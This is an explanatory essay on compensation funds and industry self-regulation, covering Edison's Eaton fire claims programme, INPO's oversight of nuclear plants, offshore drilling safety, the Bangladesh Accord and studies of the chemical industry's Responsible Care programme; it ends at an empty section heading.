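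In November 2015, a dam holding mining waste collapsed at the Samarco iron-ore mine in Brazil, killing 19 people and polluting the Doce River all the way to the Atlantic. Samarco and its owners, Vale and BHP, agreed with Brazilian authorities to fund the Renova Foundation, which would compensate people, rebuild villages and restore the river. The companies appointed most of its board.

Renova spent billions of dollars, but families from one destroyed village waited more than seven years for new homes. Fishermen and other informal workers struggled to prove their losses until a court set standard payments in 2020. In October 2024 the companies and the authorities agreed to abolish Renova under a settlement worth 170 billion reais (about $30 billion), including 38 billion already spent. Public bodies took over much of the work, while Samarco offered 35,000 reais to many people who couldn't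 document their losses, again in return for a release from further claims.

Hundreds of thousands of people sued BHP in London, where the High Court found it liable in November 2025. BHP said the court had also upheld the releases that about 240,000 of the claimants had signed in Brazil.

Unlike these funds, Union Carbide's 1989 settlement over the Bhopal gas leak did not let victims refuse the money and sue instead. A 1985 law had given the Indian government the exclusive right to represent them, and the government and the company settled every claim through the Supreme Court of India. The settlement was $470 million, or roughly $800 before interest for each of the more than 568,000 deaths and injuries the government had counted by 2010, if divided equally. Union Carbide paid promptly, but Indian officials were still distributing the money in 2004.

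### Is Edison's programme working?

Edison's compensation programme for the Eaton fire is much faster than the courts. Edison made an offer on average 36 days after receiving a substantially complete claim, according to *Why Quick Compensation Hasn't Replaced Eaton Fire Lawsuits—So Far* (Dixon, 2026), a review from RAND, a non-profit research institute. After two earlier fires caused by Edison's equipment, it took more than two years just to agree on how to mediate claims. About 60% of claims in the new programme didn't involve a lawyer. Edison supplied data for the research but didn't pay for it, according to an editor's note.

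T&D World's *Eaton Fire Claims Reach Yearly High as SCE Deadline Nears* (2026) reports that by 30 October 2026, people had submitted more than 5,550 claims and Edison had made over 3,200 offers totalling about $1.1 billion. Edison had paid more than $625 million to over 4,450 claimants. Claimants had accepted nearly 80% of the offers and declined about 2%, and the rest were pending.

That acceptance rate excludes everyone who never applied. RAND estimated that, two months before the deadline, people had filed claims for only 25% of the nearly 6,000 properties with a destroyed building. Tens of thousands of parties were suing instead. About 97% of the families of those killed took part in Feinberg's 11 September fund, but Congress had limited the airlines' liability, which made suing less attractive.

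RAND suggests several reasons for the low participation. The programme opened almost 10 months after the fire, when many people already had lawyers, and some survivors distrusted a scheme run by Edison. Edison also subtracts the insurance a claimant is entitled to, even if the insurer hasn't paid it. If the insurer in the example above had paid only $500,000 of its $700,000 limit for rebuilding, the owner would still have to pursue the insurer for the other $200,000.

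The campaign group Consumer Watchdog and lawyers for victims warned that quick offers might cover only 53% to 73% of the cost of rebuilding, according to KESQ's *SCE's wildfire recovery program offers $700 million to over 5,000 fire victims* (2026). The lawyers have an interest in saying so, since they earn nothing from people who settle without them. Some people RAND interviewed considered the offers reasonable, and others did not. An earlier study by Dixon, Schell and colleagues (2025), *Pre- and Post-Fire Property Values in the Eaton Fire Burn Area*, checked Edison's model of property values but did not assess whether the offers were fair.

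California generally holds utilities liable for property damage from fires their equipment starts, even if they weren't careless. So the chance that a homeowner would lose in court could not justify Edison halving its offers, as in the $75,000 example. A fair discount would mostly reflect the delay and lawyer's fee of suing.

Winning in court doesn't guarantee payment either. After the northern California fires of 2017 and 2018, the utility PG&E went bankrupt and set up a trust for victims. CBS News' *Years after 2017 Tubbs Fire, survivors still fighting for full compensation* (2026) reports that the trust has approved more than $19.5 billion in awards but had paid only a little over 70% of that by 30 September 2026.

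### Making a fund fairer

Some of the people who accept an early offer can't afford to wait for a better one. When Edison's programme opened, the Eaton Fire Survivors Network warned in *How Edison Can Launch Urgent Housing Relief to Keep Families Housed* (2025) that most displaced families would soon lose their insurance cover for housing. A victims' lawyer, quoted in CBS News' *SoCal Edison pays Eaton Fire victims more than $314 million*, thought the programme was finding people who were "on their last leg". Interim payments without a release, like BP's, are the best remedy because they let people pay the rent while they decide whether to settle. Paying for legal advice also helps, and Edison adds 20% to most of the award if a claimant already has a lawyer when they apply.

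Edison's release covers health problems that haven't appeared yet, according to lawyers' complaints reported by Pasadena Now. BP's separate medical settlement had a narrower release, which let people sue over illnesses diagnosed later, but they still had to prove that the spill was the cause, and few succeeded.

The timing of a release also matters. County investigators took 18 months to conclude that an out-of-service Edison tower had started the Eaton fire, according to *Edison Caused Eaton Fire, Officials Say*, a page by J&Y Law, a firm seeking victims as clients. Edison had already conceded that its equipment had probably contributed, so the finding alone may not have changed many claims. Evidence of negligence by Edison would matter more because it could increase the damages, but people who had already signed a release could not use it. A fund could promise to top up earlier settlements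 if a court later found negligence.

Lawsuits also force companies to hand over internal documents, and a fund that settled every claim would remove that obligation. This isn't yet a serious problem in Edison's case, because many people are still suing and the first trial is due in January 2027. If a fund replaces most lawsuits, the authorities could still require the company to publish the documents, as American states did in their 1998 settlement with the tobacco industry.

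RAND recommends a neutral administrator, which would deal with the conflict of interest better than hiring Feinberg and his colleague Camille Biros as consultants, as Edison did. Boeing's fund shows that a company-chosen administrator can be acceptable when claimants give up nothing. If claimants have to sign a release, a court should appoint the administrator, and the company should commit the money in advance so that the fund doesn't depend on donations.

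A fund can preserve deterrence if it costs the company at least as much as the lawsuits would have. In the earlier example, each lawsuit costs the company about $102,000 in today's money, before its own legal fees. If only 50 of 100 victims would have sued, the company would expect to pay $5.1 million. A simple fund that paid all 100 victims $75,000 each would cost it $7.5 million. Deterrence suffers mainly when the fund replaces lawsuits that victims would have brought anyway, or when someone other than the company pays.

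In California, someone other than the utility may well pay fire claims. The first $1 billion for Eaton fire claims comes from insurance funded by Edison's customers, and a state wildfire fund will cover part of the rest, according to KESQ. In 2026, while Edison was under criminal investigation over the fire, the state's largest private utilities lobbied for a permanent cap on what their shareholders would owe for future fires, even if a utility had acted imprudently (Los Angeles Times' *Utilities lobby for shield from wildfire costs* (2026)). They argued that fire risk had damaged their credit ratings and raised borrowing costs, which customers also pay. Edison said a cap would not change its focus on safety. Legislators did not pass the package of liability and compensation reforms they considered that year. Under a cap, victims would still receive their money, but customers, who can't inspect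 or repair power lines, would pay more of the cost of the company's carelessness.

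## Why has INPO held nuclear operators to its standards, and can other industries copy it?

Every American company that runs a nuclear power plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), although the law doesn't require it. INPO's inspectors can't fine anyone or close a reactor. Utilities listen to them because an accident at one plant would hurt all the others, and because an insurer and a federal regulator can punish a company that INPO can only criticise. Another industry could copy the inspections fairly easily, but would find it much harder to recreate these pressures to comply.

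### Did the utilities or the government think of it first?

Accounts of INPO's origin differ. Claims Journal credits its creation to the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the Deepwater Horizon commission's report, dates this to December 1979, two months after Kemeny's report. But according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the utilities had incorporated INPO before Kemeny's report came out.

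Documents from 1979 and 1980 show that the utilities began setting up INPO before the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island issued its report. The commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and suggested that "the recently created Institute of Nuclear Power Operations" might do the job. John Selby, who ran a Michigan utility, gave a talk titled *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events* as the report was coming out. He explained that an industry committee had proposed INPO and that a steering committee was already building it. William Lee, INPO's chairman, told federal regulators in March 1980 that many in the industry had seen the need for it in April and May of 1979, according to the transcript in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980). INPO seems to have begun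 work in December 1979, after the utilities had already decided to create it.

They still acted under pressure. Kemeny's commission began work within weeks of the accident, and Selby said that "the nuclear option was on trial, probably for its life".

Lee told the regulators that the industry had confused safety with obeying the rules, so INPO would set "benchmarks of excellence" above the legal minimum. The planners wanted a staff of 200 and a budget of $11 million a year, according to the *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*. After considering 107 candidates for president, INPO chose Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral and the first captain of the first nuclear submarine. By March 1980 he had 36 people, 11 of them on loan from utilities.

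### How an inspection reaches the chief executive

In 2010 the United States had 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. *Changing Business as Usual* describes inspection teams of about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third come from other companies' plants just for that visit. The team spends two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up its findings and reviewing them with INPO's president. It avoids checklists, which encourage box-ticking, and watches crews deal with simulated emergencies.

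The borrowed staff know the work as well as the people they are inspecting, and they go home having seen how other plants do it. INPO also matches the industry's salaries, which government agencies usually can't. The utilities fund INPO in proportion to the number of reactors they own. Its 2010 budget of $99 million came to a little under $1 million per reactor.

INPO then grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites get a 1, 40% to 50% get a 2, and 10% to 15% get a 3 or 4. A 5 leads to a shutdown, and INPO last gave a 5 in the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reveals every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At the dinner for all conference attendees, INPO announces only the 1s.

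Michael Morris, who ran American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," he said in Claims Journal. Other utilities may also lend staff to a plant with a bad grade because they want it to improve.

INPO has three further sources of influence:

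- Training. INPO set up the National Academy for Nuclear Training in 1985, and an independent board of academics and executives accredits each plant's programmes, according to Fertel (2009), in *Statement for the Record*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on this accreditation.
- Insurance. The utilities own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their plants and interruptions to their power. NEIL can read the grades at INPO's office, and it charges better plants less. A company that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and as of 2011 no company had left. Selby had expected in 1979 that the industry would make taking part in INPO a condition of new insurance.
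- The regulator. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants. A utility that ignores INPO may soon be dealing with an agency that can close its reactor.

### Paying for each other's accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much nuclear companies owe the public after an accident. Since Congress amended it in 1975, it has also made them share the cost. In 2009, Fertel, who headed the industry's lobby group, explained to the Senate how this worked. Ordinary insurance would pay the first $300 million of claims. If claims exceeded that, the owner of every reactor in the country would pay an equal share of the rest, up to $100.6 million per reactor.

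Suppose an accident in 2009 had led to $1.34 billion in claims:

share per reactor = ($1,340 million − $300 million) ÷ 104 = $10 million

A company with 10 reactors would have owed $100 million for an accident at another company's plant. At the maximum, the owners of the 104 reactors would have paid a total of about $10.5 billion. The limits have risen since, and the two layers of coverage together now provide roughly $16 billion.

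The blogger Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and argues that it led the utilities to create INPO, which he thinks regulates plants better than the NRC but at far too high a cost. The arrangement was probably only part of the reason. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island. Ordinary insurance then covered up to $140 million, so the other utilities owed nothing under the act. The accident hurt them mainly through new rules and lost public support.

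The act also charges the best-run reactor as much as the worst. It gives a company a reason to care about other companies' plants, but no reward for running its own plants well. NEIL's premiums provide some of that reward.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known success was at the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Joseph Rees tells the story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a book about INPO whose title describes the utilities' position after Three Mile Island.

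From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Peach Bottom, including employees asleep at work. A year later they counted 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in how people did their jobs, according to Three Mile Island Alert. INPO's president, Zack Pate, then wrote to the utility's chairman that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". INPO sent more letters and scheduled more inspections and meetings, but the plant kept running.

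On 31 March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant down. *Changing Business as Usual* attributes the shutdown to INPO's concerns. The NRC said at the time that it acted on information received that month that control-room operators were sleeping, playing video games and sometimes leaving the room unattended. The NRC's own paper is better evidence of its reasons. The commission closed the plant in the same month it received the information, after INPO had spent more than two years trying to persuade the company.

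INPO became much more powerful once Philadelphia Electric needed permission to restart the plant. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned the company's recovery plan. On 11 January 1988, Pate wrote to the company about the plant's history of "serious performance problems". He also called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". On 29 January, Philadelphia Electric forwarded his letter to the NRC under the name of its president, John Austin, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues". Austin resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019).

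That August the NRC proposed fining the company a record $1.25 million and 33 operators $500 to $1,000 each (Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*). The plant didn't restart until 1989.

INPO helped to remove executives at the company that ran the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, something regulators rarely manage. Rees and the oil-spill commission treat this as the moment when INPO proved its power. But the plant was already shut and losing money by then, and only the NRC could let it reopen. INPO's private warnings had achieved far less while the company could still sell electricity.

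### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors have improved. They produced about 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and more than 90% by 2010. According to NRC figures that Fertel quoted, over roughly the two decades to 2009, unplanned shutdowns fell nearly tenfold and workers' radiation exposure fell to about a sixth of its 1985 level.

It's hard to know how much of this is due to INPO, because every utility joined, leaving none to compare them with. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that a 1998 modelling study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology credited INPO's work with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. But a model's results depend on its builders' assumptions about INPO's effect, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison between real plants would be.

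Federal rules changed at the same time. After Three Mile Island, the NRC hired 146 more inspectors, and the government introduced compulsory evacuation plans and harsher penalties, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*. Utilities also had to modify their plants. The country had four control-room simulators before the accident, and later every plant had one. The Nation cites a 1995 study estimating that the new safety regime eliminated more than 90% of the profits owners could expect from existing plants. Costs that large must have changed how utilities behaved, independently of INPO.

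The timing suggests INPO deserves some of the credit. According to The Nation, the NRC's fines and citations dropped sharply in the late 1990s, after Republicans in Congress threatened its budget. Performance kept improving, so enforcement can't be the whole explanation, though the new equipment and simulators may still account for some of the improvement.

Another possible cause is new ownership. Many states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, and utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete on price. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), by the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, compared these reactors with the ones that stayed with regulated utilities. It found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% increase in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less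 time out of service. INPO inspected both groups, so its oversight can't explain the difference.

But the sales came too late to explain most of the improvement. Reactors were already producing about 85% of their maximum output in 1999, when the sales were just beginning. Some utilities may have improved earlier because they expected competition. Devanney, who is generous about INPO's early work, thinks much of the increase in output in the 1980s happened because demand for electricity caught up with an industry that had built too many plants.

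INPO also failed for many years to fix the country's largest nuclear operator, Commonwealth Edison in Illinois. In 1997, after inspecting the company's plants for well over a decade, INPO told it that its nuclear programme "has never run well" (Nuclear Engineering International). In 2000 Commonwealth Edison's parent merged with Philadelphia Electric's successor to form Exelon, whose reactors became some of the most reliable in the country. So two of INPO's worst members eventually improved, after changes of management, a merger and a great deal of advice from INPO.

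INPO probably deserves a substantial share of the credit, though nobody has shown how much, especially for training and for spreading lessons between plants, which the rules did less to encourage. Most of these figures also measure reliability, which is only loosely related to the chance of a rare, very serious accident.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio showed that a reliable plant can be very unsafe. In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in its lid. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the high-pressure water inside. The plant had run well by the usual measures, and the NRC's published indicators for it were good.

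The corrosion had taken years. Photographs from 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits on the lid, and rust had repeatedly clogged filters in the building. INPO had inspected the plant throughout this time, but neither its teams nor the NRC's inspectors understood the danger. The NRC had wanted Davis-Besse to shut down by the end of 2001 so that workers could look for cracks, but it let the owner, FirstEnergy, wait until February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that concern about the company's costs had strongly influenced the decision.

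Davis-Besse was also where a valve stuck in 1977, an unheeded warning of the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO's founders wanted to make sure that utilities learned from such incidents. After 2002 INPO also had to teach plants to question odd signs instead of getting used to them, and in 2004 it published a set of principles for a strong safety culture.

A weakness of peer inspection is that the inspectors share the industry's habits. If every plant treats a little boric acid as normal, an inspector from another plant may do the same.

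The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has complained that INPO and the NRC don't always inspect rigorously enough, and that INPO has a conflict of interest because the industry pays for it. Devanney has nearly the opposite complaint. He thinks INPO is a monopoly controlled by large utilities, with no reason to weigh a safety measure's cost against its benefit. Both could be right, since an inspector can demand too much paperwork and still miss a serious defect, such as a hole in the reactor lid.

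INPO's secrecy is harder to judge. It shares its grades with the companies and NEIL but doesn't publish them. When it passes on a lesson from one plant, it removes the plant's name. A group founded by Ralph Nader sued to see reports that INPO had voluntarily given the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them. Secrecy makes candour easier, because a utility will tell an inspector less if it expects to read about its faults in a newspaper. But people living near Peach Bottom in 1985 had no way to know what INPO knew. INPO could keep its interviews confidential and still publish the grades after a delay, which would give utilities time to fix the problems first.

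### Startups that may not join

INPO's system relies on every reactor operator being a member. In April 2026, Camacho reported that several reactor startups were reluctant to join. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only Natura Resources was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was "too early" to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee very small reactors.

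The startups have some reasonable arguments. INPO developed around large conventional plants, and many of these companies still have only designs. INPO was working with 11 reactor vendors, including some newcomers, and had confidentiality agreements with seven more companies. It had also invited new companies to join an advisory committee. Most startups may well join INPO once they need insurance.

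Companies that have never run a reactor have less reason to join INPO than the utilities had. They see the fee and the paperwork, but they have never had to pay for a shutdown that INPO might have helped them avoid. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, put the cost of even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million, so avoiding one every 10 years would roughly cover a reactor's share of INPO's 2010 budget. The shared-cost part of Price-Anderson also applies only to reactors of 100 megawatts or more. Many of the new designs are smaller, so their owners wouldn't have to help pay for an accident at someone else's plant.

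Meanwhile, the NRC was planning fewer inspections at power plants. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, justified this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and said INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". This is a fair argument for reconsidering how the two bodies divide their work at existing plants, but it doesn't apply to companies that haven't joined INPO. Even at existing plants, INPO's influence depends partly on the NRC's readiness to act, as it did at Peach Bottom, so cutting inspections could gradually make INPO less effective.

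### Why oil companies didn't get an INPO

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, President Obama's commission wanted the oil industry to create a safety institute like INPO. The oil and nuclear industries had a lot in common. One company's accident had just stopped every company from drilling in deep water, and oil companies could easily afford good inspectors. The government would never have as much expertise as the industry. But the government owned the seabed, so it could have made membership a condition of drilling there.

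The commission proposed audits by permanent staff and borrowed experts, starting with the riskiest wells. Companies would report their scores to their boards and insurers and make their contractors follow the same safety rules.

*Changing Business as Usual* also explains why the American Petroleum Institute (API) shouldn't run an oil-industry version of INPO. The commission thought the API's lobbying had damaged its technical standards. One industry representative said the standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could already meet. The government had copied many of them into its own regulations, which made those weaker too. The commission called the API "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution" because the API worked by consensus among its members.

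An institute like INPO would have been harder to run in the oil industry. A nuclear plant stays in one place and uses one of a few designs, while a drilling rig moves from well to well. Oil companies compete with one another and worry about showing inspectors their technology. They also feared that agreeing on safety rules together might break competition law. Rex Tillerson of ExxonMobil thought the industry could borrow INPO's principles but seemed to doubt it could copy the whole model.

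The biggest obstacle to copying INPO in offshore drilling may be the number of companies working on each well. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) describes how an operator plans a well, another company supplies the rig, and others design the steel casing, mix the cement and monitor the drilling. An inspector could find each company competent and still miss a dangerous gap between them. INPO can put pressure on one chief executive who controls the whole nuclear plant, but there may be no executive with that control over a rig.

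Fragmentation isn't a complete excuse, though. According to Rees, nuclear utilities had also behaved like separate islands before Three Mile Island.

In March 2011, two months after the commission reported, the API approved the Center for Offshore Safety. The centre has its own board but is part of the API, the arrangement the commission had warned against. Members agree to have outside auditors check their safety-management systems. The centre accredits the auditors and publishes combined incident figures without naming companies. The government also requires accredited audits and has recognised the centre for this purpose.

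This work is useful, and outside audits are better than a company's own assurances. But the centre has no equivalent of INPO's annual meeting, where chief executives hear one another's grades, and no insurer like NEIL that can make leaving expensive. The government never made membership a condition of drilling. We also can't tell from the centre's figures whether it made its members safer.

### Japan's late copy

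Japanese utilities used the same technology as American ones, and INPO was a much easier model for them to copy than for other industries. They already had an industry body that reviewed plants, but it didn't prevent the Fukushima disaster in March 2011. In November 2012 they replaced it with the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute. They modelled the new body on INPO, with inspections by peers and findings reported directly to chief executives.

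Its results are hard to judge because most Japanese reactors stood idle for years after Fukushima. Japan also created a stronger government regulator in 2012, so any improvement could be due to either body. The Japanese case mainly shows that having an industry inspector isn't enough, and that utilities may not give the inspector real authority until after a disaster.

### A contract instead of a common fate

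Clothing brands in Bangladesh had weaker reasons to cooperate than nuclear utilities did. A brand can leave a dangerous factory, or the country, and customers may soon forget which brands used a factory that collapsed. After the Rana Plaza collapse in 2013, the brands formed two separate safety schemes.

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh was a legally binding contract between two international union federations and more than 200 brands, most of them European. Independent engineers inspected about 1,600 factories and published what they found. Each brand had to make sure its suppliers could afford the repairs and stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a court to enforce the result.

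Walmart, Gap and other North American companies formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. It also inspected factories and cut off suppliers that wouldn't make repairs, but no union had signed it, so none could take a brand to arbitration.

The unions used the Accord's power twice, bringing cases against two brands in 2016. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it to repair factories.

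By the end of 2018, both schemes reported that factories had fixed about 90% of the problems inspectors had found, so the repair figures don't show that the binding scheme worked better. The figures were self-reported, and the Alliance's members may have tried harder because campaigners kept comparing them with the Accord. The schemes also shared some factories, so a repair that one demanded could count for both.

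The difference became clearer after the Alliance closed in 2018, at the end of its five-year term. Many of the Accord's brands signed new binding agreements with the unions, and in 2023 they extended the system to factories in Pakistan. In Bangladesh, a council that includes factory owners, brands and unions took over the inspections in 2020.

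## Did Responsible Care make chemical plants cleaner or safer?

Responsible Care probably didn't make American chemical plants cleaner. Companies in the industry's voluntary programme cut their toxic emissions no faster than other chemical companies, and one study estimates that joining raised pollution. The programme may have prevented accidents, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figure of a 69% reduction suggests.

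Unlike the Bangladesh Accord, Responsible Care began without independent inspectors or an enforceable contract. American members assessed themselves until 2005, when their trade association made outside audits compulsory. Researchers have not been able to detect any benefit from the audits.

### What members promised

Responsible Care began in Canada in 1985, the year after the Bhopal leak. By 2019 it had spread to 73 countries and to 96 of the world's 100 largest chemical producers, according to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *Delivering on our Commitments* (2019).

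The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, adopted Responsible Care in September 1988. It then changed its bylaws to require every member to take part. The association's *1990-1991 Directory* dates that change to October 1988, while *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) dates it to October 1989. The association had about 180 members, which made most of the country's basic industrial chemicals.

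The chemical industry needed a better reputation. King and Lenox cite polls in which the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

Members signed ten guiding principles and worked towards six codes, which covered emergency planning, pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport and the safe use of products. The codes listed more than 100 practices for companies to follow but did not set the results they had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. As King and Lenox point out, a company could meet that requirement by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices.

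Each year a company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Executives also met regionally to discuss their progress. The association's policy was to remove any company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had not expelled anyone by the time King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because competition law limits how far companies can jointly punish a competitor. The board also consisted of executives from the companies it would have to punish. In 1990–91 its chairman came from Exxon Chemical, and Union Carbide had a seat.

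### Who joins, and what would they have done anyway?

In an invented example, the members of a programme cut their emissions from 200 tonnes to 150, while other companies cut theirs from 100 to 70. The trade association could truthfully advertise a 25% fall, and a critic could just as truthfully reply that the members pollute more than twice as much as the other companies. Neither figure measures the programme's effect, because the members may have been dirtier before they joined and might have cut their emissions by 25% without it.

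Membership in Responsible Care works partly as insurance, because after an accident a member can say it was following the industry's accepted practices. That protection is most valuable to the companies most likely to have accidents or face lawsuits, so a scheme that can't turn anyone away may attract the worst performers. Economists call this problem adverse selection. A member that nobody checks can also adopt the programme only on paper and free-ride on the work of the others.

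King and Lenox describe three ways a scheme without penalties could still work: executives might be embarrassed in front of their peers, companies might come to see pollution differently, and cleaner companies might teach the others how to cut pollution cheaply. Dirty companies would have the most to learn, so attracting them would be good if they then improved.

### Members improved no faster

King and Lenox tested this with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions reported by factories. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996, but they were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants.

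Adding up pounds of emissions would treat food colouring like phosgene, a chemical weapon. King and Lenox therefore weighted each chemical by how small a spill the government requires companies to report. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then compared each plant with others in the same line of business:

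relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size, product and year

They put the result on a common scale and averaged it across each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight. A positive score means a company pollutes more than expected for its size and products.

Companies with worse scores and companies in dirtier parts of the industry were more likely to be members, which fits adverse selection. But members were also larger, more focused on chemicals and better known (King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students which names they recognised). Such companies have the most to lose from a bad industry reputation, which helps to explain why anyone joined a scheme that also protected non-members.

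From 1990 to 1996, Responsible Care members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was about 0.045 points a year, on a scale where the standard deviation among companies was 0.8. King and Lenox then compared each company with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference between members and non-members. Companies still improved more slowly while they were members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This second estimate of the programme's effect relies only on companies that joined or left during those years, and there weren't many.

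Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more, perhaps by directing outside pressure towards them. If so, comparing the two groups understates the programme's effect on the industry as a whole.

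They also considered whether members only looked dirtier in 1990 because they reported their emissions more carefully. If so, members may have improved more slowly because they had already made the easy cuts. The study's models explain little of the variation in how fast companies improved, partly because emissions tend to drop suddenly when a plant installs new equipment. These are good reasons not to conclude from the study that Responsible Care did harm, but they aren't evidence that it worked.

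### Evidence from a company's other plants

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with companies' choice to join Responsible Care. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but don't otherwise affect pollution at the plant.

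An earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates the idea with Dow Chemical. Suppose local politicians in New Jersey force Dow to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the work. If Dow joins, all its plants become members, including one in Louisiana. Politics in New Jersey shouldn't directly affect pollution in Louisiana, so if emissions change at plants like the Louisiana one, the programme is a likely cause.

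Single-plant companies have no other plants to use in this way, so for the full sample the researchers relied on whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care began and on how common participation was in its part of the industry.

One study found that plants owned by Responsible Care members emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. Emissions across the sample were falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equalled roughly four years of reductions. Members' pollution intensity, which adjusts for how much a plant produces, was 15.1% higher.

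The method fails if what happens in New Jersey affects Louisiana. Dow might install the same new equipment at its Louisiana plant, which would make Responsible Care look better than it was. But Dow might also move its dirtiest work there, which would make the programme look worse. The researchers tested their instruments, but such tests can't rule out every such connection between plants.

King and Lenox had suggested that members might feel less outside pressure once they could point to the programme, and then try less hard. This is a plausible explanation for why joining a clean-up programme would raise pollution, though neither study observed managers making that choice. It seems safer to conclude that Responsible Care failed to cut emissions than that it increased them.

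The programme was also meant to improve the industry's reputation. The smaller spillovers that Barnett and King found suggest it may have done so without making the plants cleaner. King and Lenox had noted the danger that a trade association can protect a reputation simply by changing what people think.

### Did it prevent accidents?

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favourable conclusion about safety in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a study of 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

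Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants, but members also tended to run more hazardous plants. After correcting for this and for companies' choice to join, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that members' plants had 1.32 accidents per 100 with the programme and would have had 4.31 without it, a reduction of 69%.

The researchers' instrument was the share of a company's toxic emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants. Federal law required companies to control these pollutants, so a company that emitted a lot of them could join for the publicity and have little extra to do under the pollution code. The researchers argue that the share shouldn't affect accidents directly, because burning off fumes before they leave a chimney doesn't stop a worker falling or a tank bursting. This is reasonable, but a company with many hazardous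 pollutants may also handle more dangerous chemicals. The researchers tried to account for that by controlling for each plant's pollution intensity.

There are several reasons to doubt the size of the effect:

- There were only 304 accidents in 14 years, and the result narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.
- The estimate implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as other companies' plants.
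- For accidents linked to process safety or to the programme's codes, the estimated reduction was 5.75 per 100 plants. These accidents are a subset of the total, so the programme can't have prevented more of them than of all accidents together, unless it caused other kinds.
- A simpler method, which compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100.
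- The study found no statistically significant effect on fatal accidents, though there were only about 100 of those.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate the savings from avoided accidents at $180 million to $800 million a year. The estimate is rough because it assumes that a typical accident causes $26 million of property damage, while some of the accidents they counted could have killed or injured workers without damaging much equipment.

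Both methods found a reduction in accidents, so Responsible Care probably prevented some, but I trust the smaller estimate more.

### Why safety might improve when emissions don't

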